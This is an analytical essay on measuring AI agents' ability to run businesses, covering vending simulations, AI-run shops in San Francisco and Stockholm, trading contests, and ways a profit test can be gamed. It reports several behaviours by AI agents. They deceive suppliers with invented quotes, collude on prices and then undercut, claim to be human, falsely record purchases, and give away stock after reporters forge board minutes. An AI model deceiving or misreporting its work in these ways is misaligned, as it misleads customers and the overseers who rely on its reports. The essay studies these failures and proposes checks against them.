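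The organisers could judge the task's difficulty much better by giving experienced human teams the same money, deadline and business. If nine out of ten teams lost money, the AI's loss would mean little, but it would look much worse if nine out of ten made a profit. The organisers could also have the same human helpers work with a much weaker AI. If that business did equally well, the helpers or the market were probably responsible. These comparisons would replace the guesses in the table with measurements, although people and AI may find different parts of the work hard.

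If an AI ran an existing business, its results could be compared with the business's past performance. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that a startup called Skyfall AI plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce firm and have its AI gradually take over much of the work from people, in areas such as pricing, marketing and customer support. The AI would not have to find a product that people want, which removes some of the luck but also one of the hardest parts of Suleyman's test.

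The most worthwhile version of the test would set a modest profit target, cover several unfamiliar businesses, include human teams and publish a record of every run. It would cost far more than a benchmark and take months, and the developers would probably release a better model before it finished. Most real trials have been much smaller. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, an AI agent ran a shop in the company's office.

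## AI agents running real shops

The idea for Project Vend came from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. They wanted to know why models that did well on short tasks had not become useful co-workers, and suspected that the models could not stay on track through long ones. They therefore kept each step easy, so that the difficulty came from doing many steps in a row.

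### The simulated vending machine

In the original Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up popular products and emails wholesalers, and another language model writes their replies using real information about each company. The goods arrive a few days later. The agent then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

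The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words), so it has to keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
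| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The models performed erratically from one run to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run it assumed its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The human score is only a rough guide, since it comes from one person who had never seen the task and played for five hours.

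Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with $11,182, starting from $500. Because the rules and length changed, this score can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Opus 5's result was roughly 18% of that.

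A model's balance also depends on its competitors. In a version called the Arena, several agents run rival vending machines and can email each other. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 made over a third less than its average when it ran a machine without competitors.

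A lower balance may reflect more honest dealing as well as weaker ability. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and had stopped deceiving others to get ahead. The later Fable 5 went back to such tactics and told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Business Arena, a newer simulation of a cross-border online shop, therefore traces gains and losses to particular actions.

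### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first real trial. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so even this shop was partly simulated.

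Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell dangerous items, but it was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

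For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At the end of March, it began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic does not know why this happened. The shop lost money, and Anthropic published a graph of the decline without stating the total loss.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how the shop did much better later in the year. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The staff also told it to check costs and delivery times before replying to a request, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Claudius opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic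 again did not report the total profit.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had much the same weaknesses as Claudius.

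It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed at the same time. Anthropic also admits that its employees, who were the customers, had grown tired of pressing for deals. People still approved every purchase and sometimes had to step in. For example, both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

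### The newsroom machine

From mid-November 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal spent three weeks with a Claudius machine in their newsroom. Their colleague Joanna Stern, whose account appears in To Vima, stocked the machine herself and recorded its contents, since it had no sensors.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule, and it cut every price to zero. The agent also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

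After a week, the experimenters switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The two agents resisted pressure for a while, until a reporter produced fake board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again. Stern calls the business bankrupt but gives no final balance.

The same model was running Anthropic's shop that autumn, and that shop did much better, so the customers clearly mattered a great deal. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that long conversations may have filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. That could explain why the agent lost track of its instructions, but the fake minutes would have been a problem on the first day too.

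Agents had become harder to fool by the following summer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter from the hotel, and the agent rejected it. But the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies arrived just in time.

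### Andon Market

By 2026 Andon Labs thought running vending machines was too easy for the best models. Its launch post, excerpted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, says the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop to make the task harder. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models and started with $100,000 and a company credit card.

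Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also chose the stock, which includes books, candles, board games and its own art prints. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

Luna, the AI running a shop in San Francisco, failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, Moneywise reports. It also told a television network why it stocked a certain brand of tea, although the shop sold none. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) put the loss at $13,000 in late April. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGate found that the balance had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens. The reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, according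 to the account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). No later balance seems to have been published.

The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. Luna set wages at $22 to $24 an hour, so two full-time workers alone would cost about $40,000 over five months. If revenue did not even cover the tokens, rent and stock would add to the loss. The displayed balance therefore probably leaves out some costs that Andon Labs pays separately.

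It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. Petersson told Fortune that his agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker, but a clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" while an AI has a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker in August for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

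### The Stockholm café

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona as manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first. The agent arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, set up accounts with bakeries and hired two baristas. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

Running the café went less smoothly than opening it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists some of the problems from the first weeks. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. It placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* reports that Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms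 of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first 14 days. Some of it came from people who liked the idea of an AI café. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue figure includes both payments, they made up more than a quarter of it.

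Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a June visit to the café, where a wall screen showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000. By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5 to compare the two. A barista found the new version much fussier about checking stock, but most of the menu was still unavailable that day. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a Sunday delivery for 5 a.m., when the café was locked.

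The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs had presumably put in more money or taken over some of the bills. The café still made no profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. At 80 kronor each, a plausible price for a coffee and a bun, ten purchases would bring in 800 kronor a day, compared with an average of about 3,100 in the first two weeks. A café with ten customers a day couldn't pay a human manager either, so the token bill doesn't show that AI managers are expensive.

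### How well the simulation predicted the shops

| Trial | Period | Model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month in spring 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | A loss, with no total stated |
| Project Vend, second phase | Later in 2025 | Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks, with no total stated |
| Newsroom machine | Three weeks from mid-November 2025 | Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Bankrupt, after passing $1,000 in the red |
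| Andon Market | From April 2026 | Claude models | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September |
| Stockholm café | From April 2026 | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | 94% of the starting money gone by June, no profit by November |

Bad record-keeping had already appeared in the simulation. Even in its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom. Mona did something similar with the café's 6,000 napkins. In both the simulation and the Fortune test, agents treated goods as delivered when they had not arrived. The simulated agents also did almost nothing for long periods, and Luna has trouble acting without a direct prompt, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

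Researchers disagree about the cause of these errors. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Backlund and Petersson, however, had found no clear link in the simulation between a full memory and a failed run. These accounts could both be right, since lost records would explain duplicate orders but not why an agent would write to the FBI about a $2 fee. More memory alone would not have helped the agent in the Fortune test, because its own notes were wrong.

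The original simulation modeled buyers with a formula, so it couldn't show how an agent would handle customers who argue or forge board minutes. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines when it designed the second version, which is partly why that version includes refund demands and dishonest suppliers.

The simulation also left out physical facts. Its original scoring counted unsold stock at full wholesale price, so the canned tomatoes would have counted as an asset. It also assigned every product a basic level of sales, so a sensibly priced machine always had buyers. Andon Market's main trouble in September was that hardly anyone came in, and better record-keeping would not have changed that.

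Higher simulated scores were only loosely associated with better real results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a healthy profit in the simulation, yet its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money in Anthropic's office a few weeks later. Newer models did better in both the simulation and the office. But by the time Opus 5 set its record in July 2026, Luna and Mona were losing money in harder businesses. The simulation seems to be a fair guide to whether an agent can run a vending machine for cooperative customers, but a poor one for almost any other shop.

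This comparison is based on five trials, and the model, tools, customers and type of business often changed together. The newsroom trial came closest to a controlled comparison because two models served the same buyers. Both ended up giving everything away. The café's change from Gemini to GPT-5.5 is less useful for comparing models because the novelty was wearing off at the same time.

### What a small shop measures

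Running a vending machine takes persistence, accurate records and the ability to say no, but very little invention, because the products already exist and the customers work nearby. Suleyman's test demands much more, since it starts with researching and designing a new product. A café or a boutique requires more judgement than a vending machine about what people might want. The agents did worst in these two businesses, though both also cost much more to run.

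The buyers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees knew how the model worked and enjoyed trying to break it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Such customers can lower profits by demanding absurd bargains, or raise them by ordering logo-engraved metal cubes that few people elsewhere would buy. Andon Market's visitors often came to see the AI. The shop advertises its press coverage on its website, but when the clerk spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into a shift, only two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

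As with Suleyman's test, the losses are weak evidence about general ability, especially since nobody has given a human manager the same lease, budget and staff for comparison. Some of the individual mistakes are better evidence, because hardly any competent adult would forget an attendance policy they had written or buy 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and an agent that does so lacks something most people have.

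Anthropic concluded after the first phase that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes. The second phase partly supported this. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful makes them poor negotiators, since they treat a customer as a friend to please. It thinks simulations "only get you so far", and says it set up the shop partly to see what unexpected situations would arise.

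Andon Labs says it runs the café to find failures before agents operate without oversight, not as a commercial venture. By that standard, the eggs and the locked door were useful results. Petersson told Fortune that he doesn't think humans can do much better than AI agents at running vending machines. That is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that a good human strategy would earn more than five times as much as Opus 5 in the simulation. An office fridge may offer less room for clever strategy than the simulated machine, but finding out would require having a human run a shop from the same fridge.

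Petersson expects that AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years and a health-care business in about five. He acknowledges that agents still struggle when "you ask a hundred things in parallel". The two-year forecast looks very optimistic, because a large retailer does far more than a hundred things at once and Luna has trouble running one shop. But Anthropic's shop went from selling metal cubes at a loss to having mostly profitable weeks in under nine months.

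## How a test of making money can be passed without general ability

The AI-run shops in San Francisco and Stockholm lost money, so nobody has yet had to decide what a large profit would prove. It could come from general ability, but also from luck, people who helped or bought out of curiosity, broken rules, or long preparation for a single market.

### Gambling with the starting money

The simplest way to turn $100,000 into $1 million is to gamble. Suppose a program that knows nothing about business makes only fair bets, on which it neither gains nor loses on average, and stops when it has either nothing or $1 million. Its average final wealth must still be $100,000. If *p* is the chance that it reaches $1 million, then *p* × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and *p* is 10%. The chance is the same whether the program bets on coins, horses or shares, and whatever amounts it bets.

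A casino offers slightly worse odds. An American roulette wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and two green zeros, so a bet on red wins with probability *w* = 18/38 and loses with probability *l* = 20/38. The best plan is to bet boldly, which means staking everything or, once that would overshoot, just enough to reach the target. Three wins in a row take the gambler from $100,000 to $800,000, and this happens 10.6% of the time. The gambler then bets $200,000. A win completes the million, and a loss leaves $600,000. From there a bet of $400,000 either completes the million or leaves $200,000, and two more wins would bring the gambler back to $800,000. If *V* is the chance of success from $800,000, then

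*V* = *w* + *l*(*w* + *l* *w*² *V*),

which gives 77%. The chance from the beginning is therefore 10.6% × 77%, or about 8%. Timid gamblers do far worse. With bets of $10,000 at a time, the chance falls to about one in 20,000, because the casino takes its cut of many more bets.

A gambler making fair bets has only a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, but if many try, at least one will probably succeed. The chance that ten independent gamblers all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one passes 65% of the time. With fifty gamblers, at least one passes 99.5% of the time. If the winner writes a popular post and the others say nothing, the public hears only about the AI that succeeded.

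Suleyman's original rules required a retail platform, which excludes casinos but not risky products. An AI could spend all its money on one untested toy that has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a craze and bringing in $1 million, and that would be worthless otherwise. The AI would have the same odds as the fair gambler, although its records would contain suppliers, invoices and advertisements.

A pass could even be evidence against general ability. Suppose a careful general system has a 5% chance of reaching $1 million, and a narrow system that gambles has a 10% chance. An observer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system was general should lower that to 11% after a pass, because a general system is half as likely to pass as a narrow one.

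Registering every attempt in advance solves the problem of unreported failures. If one of ten registered systems succeeds, luck can explain the result. Four or more successes would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.

Lowering the target makes failure more informative, but it also makes the test easier to pass by gambling. A gambler making fair bets who starts with $100,000 and stops at $120,000 succeeds 83% of the time and loses everything the other 17%, for an average profit of zero. A test with a modest target should therefore score the average profit over many runs, including losses, instead of the share of runs that reach the target. It should also cap the profit that counts from any single run, so that one jackpot can't raise the average much.

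### AI models trading real money

Trading contests show how much an AI's profits over a few weeks can depend on luck. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in its Alpha Arena contest. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that after just over a fortnight, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had made $2,232 and DeepSeek had made $489. The other four had lost between $3,081 and $6,267. Yet on 27 October, about a week before the end, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money.

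A blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025), examined whether doubling the money had required any skill. The blogger simulated traders that bought and sold the same assets at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had by that point. If six such traders had entered the contest independently, the chance of at least one doing that well would have been 47%.

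Later contests had many more entries. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a second Alpha Arena, in which eight models traded American technology shares under four sets of conditions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record. Their laboratory ran an event with 3,505 funded accounts, and in each one a copy of the same Qwen model traded joke cryptocurrencies with a user's real money.

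| Contest | Entries | Length | Entries in profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | 6 | Just over two weeks | 2 (33%) | 28% of all the money lost |
| Alpha Arena, second round | 32 | Two weeks | 6 (19%) | About a third of all the money lost |
| Barton and colleagues' event | 3,505 | Three weeks | About 570 (16%) | Median account lost 51% |

The last row shows the effect of many entrants most clearly. About 570 people could truthfully have said that their AI made money, although the typical account lost half its value. ThinkAdvisor also cites a blog that followed 11 such contests. At least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two.

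Fees in these contests lower the expected return on each trade, as the zeros in roulette do for each bet. Barton and colleagues' event charged 2.3% on each currency exchange. An agent that bought a coin with its whole balance and then sold it all, and did this ten times, would have lost 37% to fees even if no price had moved.

Small differences in timing can also affect results. Barton and colleagues later ran agents that traded at live prices, mostly with pretend money, in accounts of $10,000. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In one comparison, two agents differed only in that their schedules were 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21. A contest that gives each model a single account therefore can't show whether the winner traded better or happened to start at a better time.

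Rankings have also changed between contests. Qwen came first in the first Alpha Arena, and DeepSeek was the only other model to make money. In a currency-trading test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (July 2026), Qwen came first again, with a gain of 9.9%, but DeepSeek came last, with a loss of 15.1%. Qwen's second win may reflect some skill, but two contests are too few to tell. The models that did best on the school's reasoning tests did not necessarily make the most money.

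The public record may also leave out real successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in ThinkAdvisor's article that the owners of a trading agent that really works will keep quiet about it. If so, lucky systems make up a larger share of published successes than of all successes.

Skill is also unusually hard to show in trading, since most professional fund managers fail to beat the market. A good manager has more room to do better than average with an online shop, so luck probably explains less of a shop's profit than of a trader's. Only repeated runs could show how much less.

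### Help that the accounts don't show

People can contribute a great deal to an "autonomous" business without leaving much trace. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten cryptocurrency projects that presented themselves as AI investment agents. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Four of the projects used public blockchain addresses, so anyone could look up their transactions, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether software had started a trade or a person had signed it by hand.

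In Barton and colleagues' event, described in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), users set up the agents and supplied the money, but only the agents could trade. Every account used the same model, yet the users' choices seem to have mattered. Among the 87 users who adjusted their agent's settings and never chatted with it, 41% made a profit, compared with 16% of all accounts. These users may have been more experienced or lucky, but a test that reported only the model's name would have hidden the difference.

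Human approval matters even more when a business depends on several decisions. Suppose there are ten, and each of the AI's proposals has an even chance of being sound. Working alone, the AI gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If an experienced person rejects every bad proposal and asks for another, the business always gets all ten right, after about 20 proposals, and its owner can still say that the AI came up with every idea.

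The remedy is a complete log of what people did, including each rejection and hint, and how many hours they spent. The organisers should hire the helpers themselves, because the developer's staff have a strong interest in the AI passing. Helpers could sign documents, carry boxes and refuse anything illegal or dangerous, but they would have to carry out orders that were merely foolish. That rule will cost money, but without it nobody could learn whether the AI can tell a foolish order from a good one.

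### Buying because an AI is selling

A famous owner can be worth more to an agent than its starting capital. Felix, the agent that earned most of its money from advice and tools for people interested in AI agents, sold a guide for $29. An agent would need about 34,500 buyers to take in $1 million from such a guide. If its owner had a million followers, the agent could advertise to them for free and would need 3.4% of them to buy. An unknown seller who had to spend $20 on advertising per buyer would spend about $690,000 to get the same number.

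Truth Terminal and the Stockholm café also owed part of their income to people's interest in AI. Such attention can also hurt a business. Journalists talked the AI running a newsroom vending machine into giving away its stock. Either way, the result depends on how people feel about AI, and a shop with a human manager would not have the same customers.

Organisers can deal with most of this by having the AI trade under an ordinary brand and keeping the test out of the news until it ends. Customers rarely know who manages an online shop, so this doesn't have to involve lying to them. If a customer asks, the AI should answer truthfully, and the organisers can leave that sale out of the score. They should also exclude products about AI, and sales to the developer's employees, investors and followers.

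### The one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024, Sam Altman popularized another business milestone, a one-person company worth a billion dollars. He said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first such company would appear (Fortune, 2024). He added that this would have been unimaginable without AI.

A one-person company worth $1 billion is a weak test of general AI because the founder can supply all the judgement and leave only the routine work to software. Small companies also reached such valuations before large language models existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Going from 13 people to one would be a remarkable gain in productivity, but it would not require a machine that can do most intellectual work.

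The number of employees is also a poor measure of how many people do the work, because it leaves out contractors. A company with two employees could have 500 contractors.

In 2026 several news outlets concluded that the prediction had come true, or nearly. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* describes the enthusiasm for Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs that The New York Times called a $1.8 billion company with two employees. Forrester found the story less promising on closer inspection. Clinicians have to prescribe these drugs and pharmacies have to prepare and send them, but a company that buys their services doesn't count these people as employees.

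Medvi also received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Moon, Alkire and Close. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the agency sent 30 such letters on 20 February 2026 over "false or misleading" claims about compounded drugs, which are versions that a pharmacy mixes itself. The FDA said the companies had implied that these drugs were the same as approved ones and had obscured who made them, according to AmSpa's *FDA Targets Telehealth Compounded GLP-1 Marketing in New Warning Letters* (2026).

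The warning letter is an accusation, and it doesn't show that AI was responsible for the claims. But it is a good reason not to treat Medvi's sales as a measure of what AI can do. If misleading claims brought in some customers, the sales to those customers reflect how well the claims worked, and a person could have written the claims just as easily.

Less spectacular one-person companies are becoming common. *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article, relays a Wall Street Journal report on Ben Broca, who has no employees and sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. His company had 10,000 paying customers within months and expected $10 million in revenue in 2026. But Broca lost money on many customers because he paid Anthropic for each use of its Claude models, and he later switched to free Chinese ones. He had also raised $30 million from investors, three times the year's expected revenue.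 The company would pass a test based on sales even if it never earned back the investors' money.

The same report cites figures from the payment company Stripe showing that thousands of one-person businesses on its platform have revenue above $1 million. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with revenue above $10 million tripled. This growth is much better evidence about AI's economic effects than the first billion-dollar company would be, which will be the most extreme result among a huge number of attempts and will probably owe a lot to luck.

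### Profits that come from breaking the rules

Even a bank balance can overstate how much money an AI has made. Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, spends $40,000 on advertising and takes $950,000 in advance orders for a gadget it hasn't made yet. Its account now holds $1,010,000, so it passes the test. But it owes its customers gadgets that will cost $800,000 to make and deliver. Filling those orders would leave it with at most $210,000, and less after taxes and refunds.

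The organisers should subtract what the business owes and wait six months before closing the books, which would be long enough for most refunds, disputed card payments and unpaid invoices to appear. An AI would then gain nothing by delaying payments to its suppliers until after the deadline.

Deception is hard to detect from financial accounts. In a simulated vending business, Opus 4.8 earned less than its more deceptive predecessors. A contest that ranks systems only by profit would favour the model that lies, and training systems on profit alone would probably make them lie more.

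A person should therefore read a random sample of the AI's advertisements and messages. If 2% of them are deceptive, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Detecting rarer lies requires a larger sample, and a person should check everything about health, money or safety before customers see it. A serious breach should void the run, however much the business earned.

The people in the comparison group need the same checks as the AI, because otherwise a human team that broke the rules could beat an AI that followed them. *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026) reports that American regulators accused Hims & Hers, a much larger online health company with an ordinary staff, of misleading its customers and illegally sharing their health data with advertisers. The company calls the claims baseless.

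Some ways of making money harm people who never appear in the accounts. If an AI sends a million unwanted messages to find 500 customers, its accounts show the 500 sales but not the time other recipients spend deleting the messages. No accounting rule will cover every such case, so the organisers would also have to forbid the obvious ones, such as mass messaging and fake reviews.

### Preparing for one market

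Developers can also put most of the necessary knowledge into the system before the test, for example by running practice shops on the same platform to learn which photographs sell and when advertisements are cheap. The finished system might then need very little judgement.

Barton and colleagues give several examples of software mattering more than the model. Their agents saw a list of the top three coins in each of three groups, rising, falling and heavily traded. A coin ranked third among the risers attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as one ranked fourth, because the fourth was not on the list. A fixed rule that closed a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain beat the agents' own decisions about when to sell by an average of 0.39% of the position. When the researchers gave three leading models the same 416 recorded situations, they could not measure any difference in the quality of the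 decisions.

The differences between models might still matter in a business that requires more than choosing what to buy and when to sell. But in this setting, a developer who added the selling rule would have improved the results without making the AI any more capable.

Training can be just as narrow. The same laboratory trained a model on 41,203 recorded turns from its own trading system, and the model's error score on the laboratory's internal trading benchmark fell from 119 to 96. Nobody has reported whether the model became better at anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which applies to profit targets as much as to exam questions.

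Agents prepared for the wrong thing can lose money in a real market. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes live events where people's agents staked money on predictions, with a practice scoreboard to guide them. In one round in New York, five agents reversed some of their models' predictions because the reversed ones fitted the practice scores better. All five lost money, between 10.1% and 34.3%, while all six agents that left the predictions alone gained between 11.9% and 21.8%. Eleven agents in one round is a small sample, but the two groups' results did not overlap.

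A larger set of tests gave similar results. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports that practice scores from randomly chosen days exceeded private test scores by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs, on a measure whose maximum is 1. The gap was smaller when developers practised on earlier days and tested on later ones, as a real trader has to.

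These results suggest that changing the conditions after the developers have finished would expose a lot of narrow preparation. A new month of trading changes the prices but not the task, so it exposes only systems that had adapted to old prices. The organisers have to change the business itself to expose a system that can only trade or run one kind of shop.

### Are paying customers hard to fool?

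Someone could object that this underrates the market. A judge who grades a report loses nothing by being wrong, but customers spend their own money, so they have good reason to look carefully. On this view, if 20,000 strangers choose an AI's product over its rivals, the product must be worth having.

This argument works well for products whose quality buyers can judge soon after they pay. Someone who buys stale coffee notices that morning and goes elsewhere the next day. Rivals can offer better coffee, and dissatisfied customers can warn others. This feedback is broader and better motivated than any panel of judges could provide. A café that keeps its regular customers for a year, at a price that covers its costs, is almost certainly giving them something they want.

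The argument is much weaker when faults appear late. A patient may never find out whether a drug worked or the illness passed by itself. A client who buys bad tax advice may hear about it three years later, after a six-month test has ended. Buyers of digital work can also miss faults, since an attractive picture may hide a useless 3D model. Automated judges have passed a lot of work that people rejected.

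Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to grow. In their theory, AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it. Firms then have an incentive to sell what they call "counterfeit utility", output that satisfies every available measure without doing what the buyer wanted. They warn of a "Hollow Economy" with enormous recorded output and much less real benefit. The theory is a forecast, but the incentive already exists wherever checking costs more than the product.

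Price is least connected to value when people speculate, because they buy in the hope of selling to someone else at a higher price. Yu and colleagues studied 11 cryptocurrency funds that AI agents supposedly managed. The funds still had more than $30 million in paper gains, while holders of the agents' tokens had lost $191.7 million in total. The best-performing 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all the gains. Some agents' tokens were worth over 10,000 times the money the agent managed. Spending their own money did not make these buyers good judges of the agents.

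A test can draw on customers' judgment if it is limited to products they can evaluate quickly and counts repeat purchases and refunds as well as sales. It should exclude investments, collectibles, medicines and anything else whose value buyers learn only later. These limits narrow the test but make the profits much easier to interpret.

### A test that is harder to game

A better test would combine these remedies. Developers would first register their systems and hand over a final version, along with the scoring rules they accept. The organisers would then draw four businesses by lot from a list of, say, 200 ordinary trades. If a developer had prepared thoroughly for ten of those trades, the chance that at least one of the ten would be drawn is only about 19%.

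Each AI system would run each business five times, for 20 runs in all, with $100,000 per run and six months to trade. Twenty human teams of two would run the same businesses with the same money, rules and anonymity. Accountants would count at most $50,000 of profit from any one run, so a system that only gambled would average no better than zero.

The organisers should publish profit both before and after the cost of labour and computing. Two people's wages for six months could easily come to $96,000, which would ruin almost any business with $100,000 in capital. Profit before those costs shows who made better decisions, while profit after them shows whether an owner would save money by using the AI.

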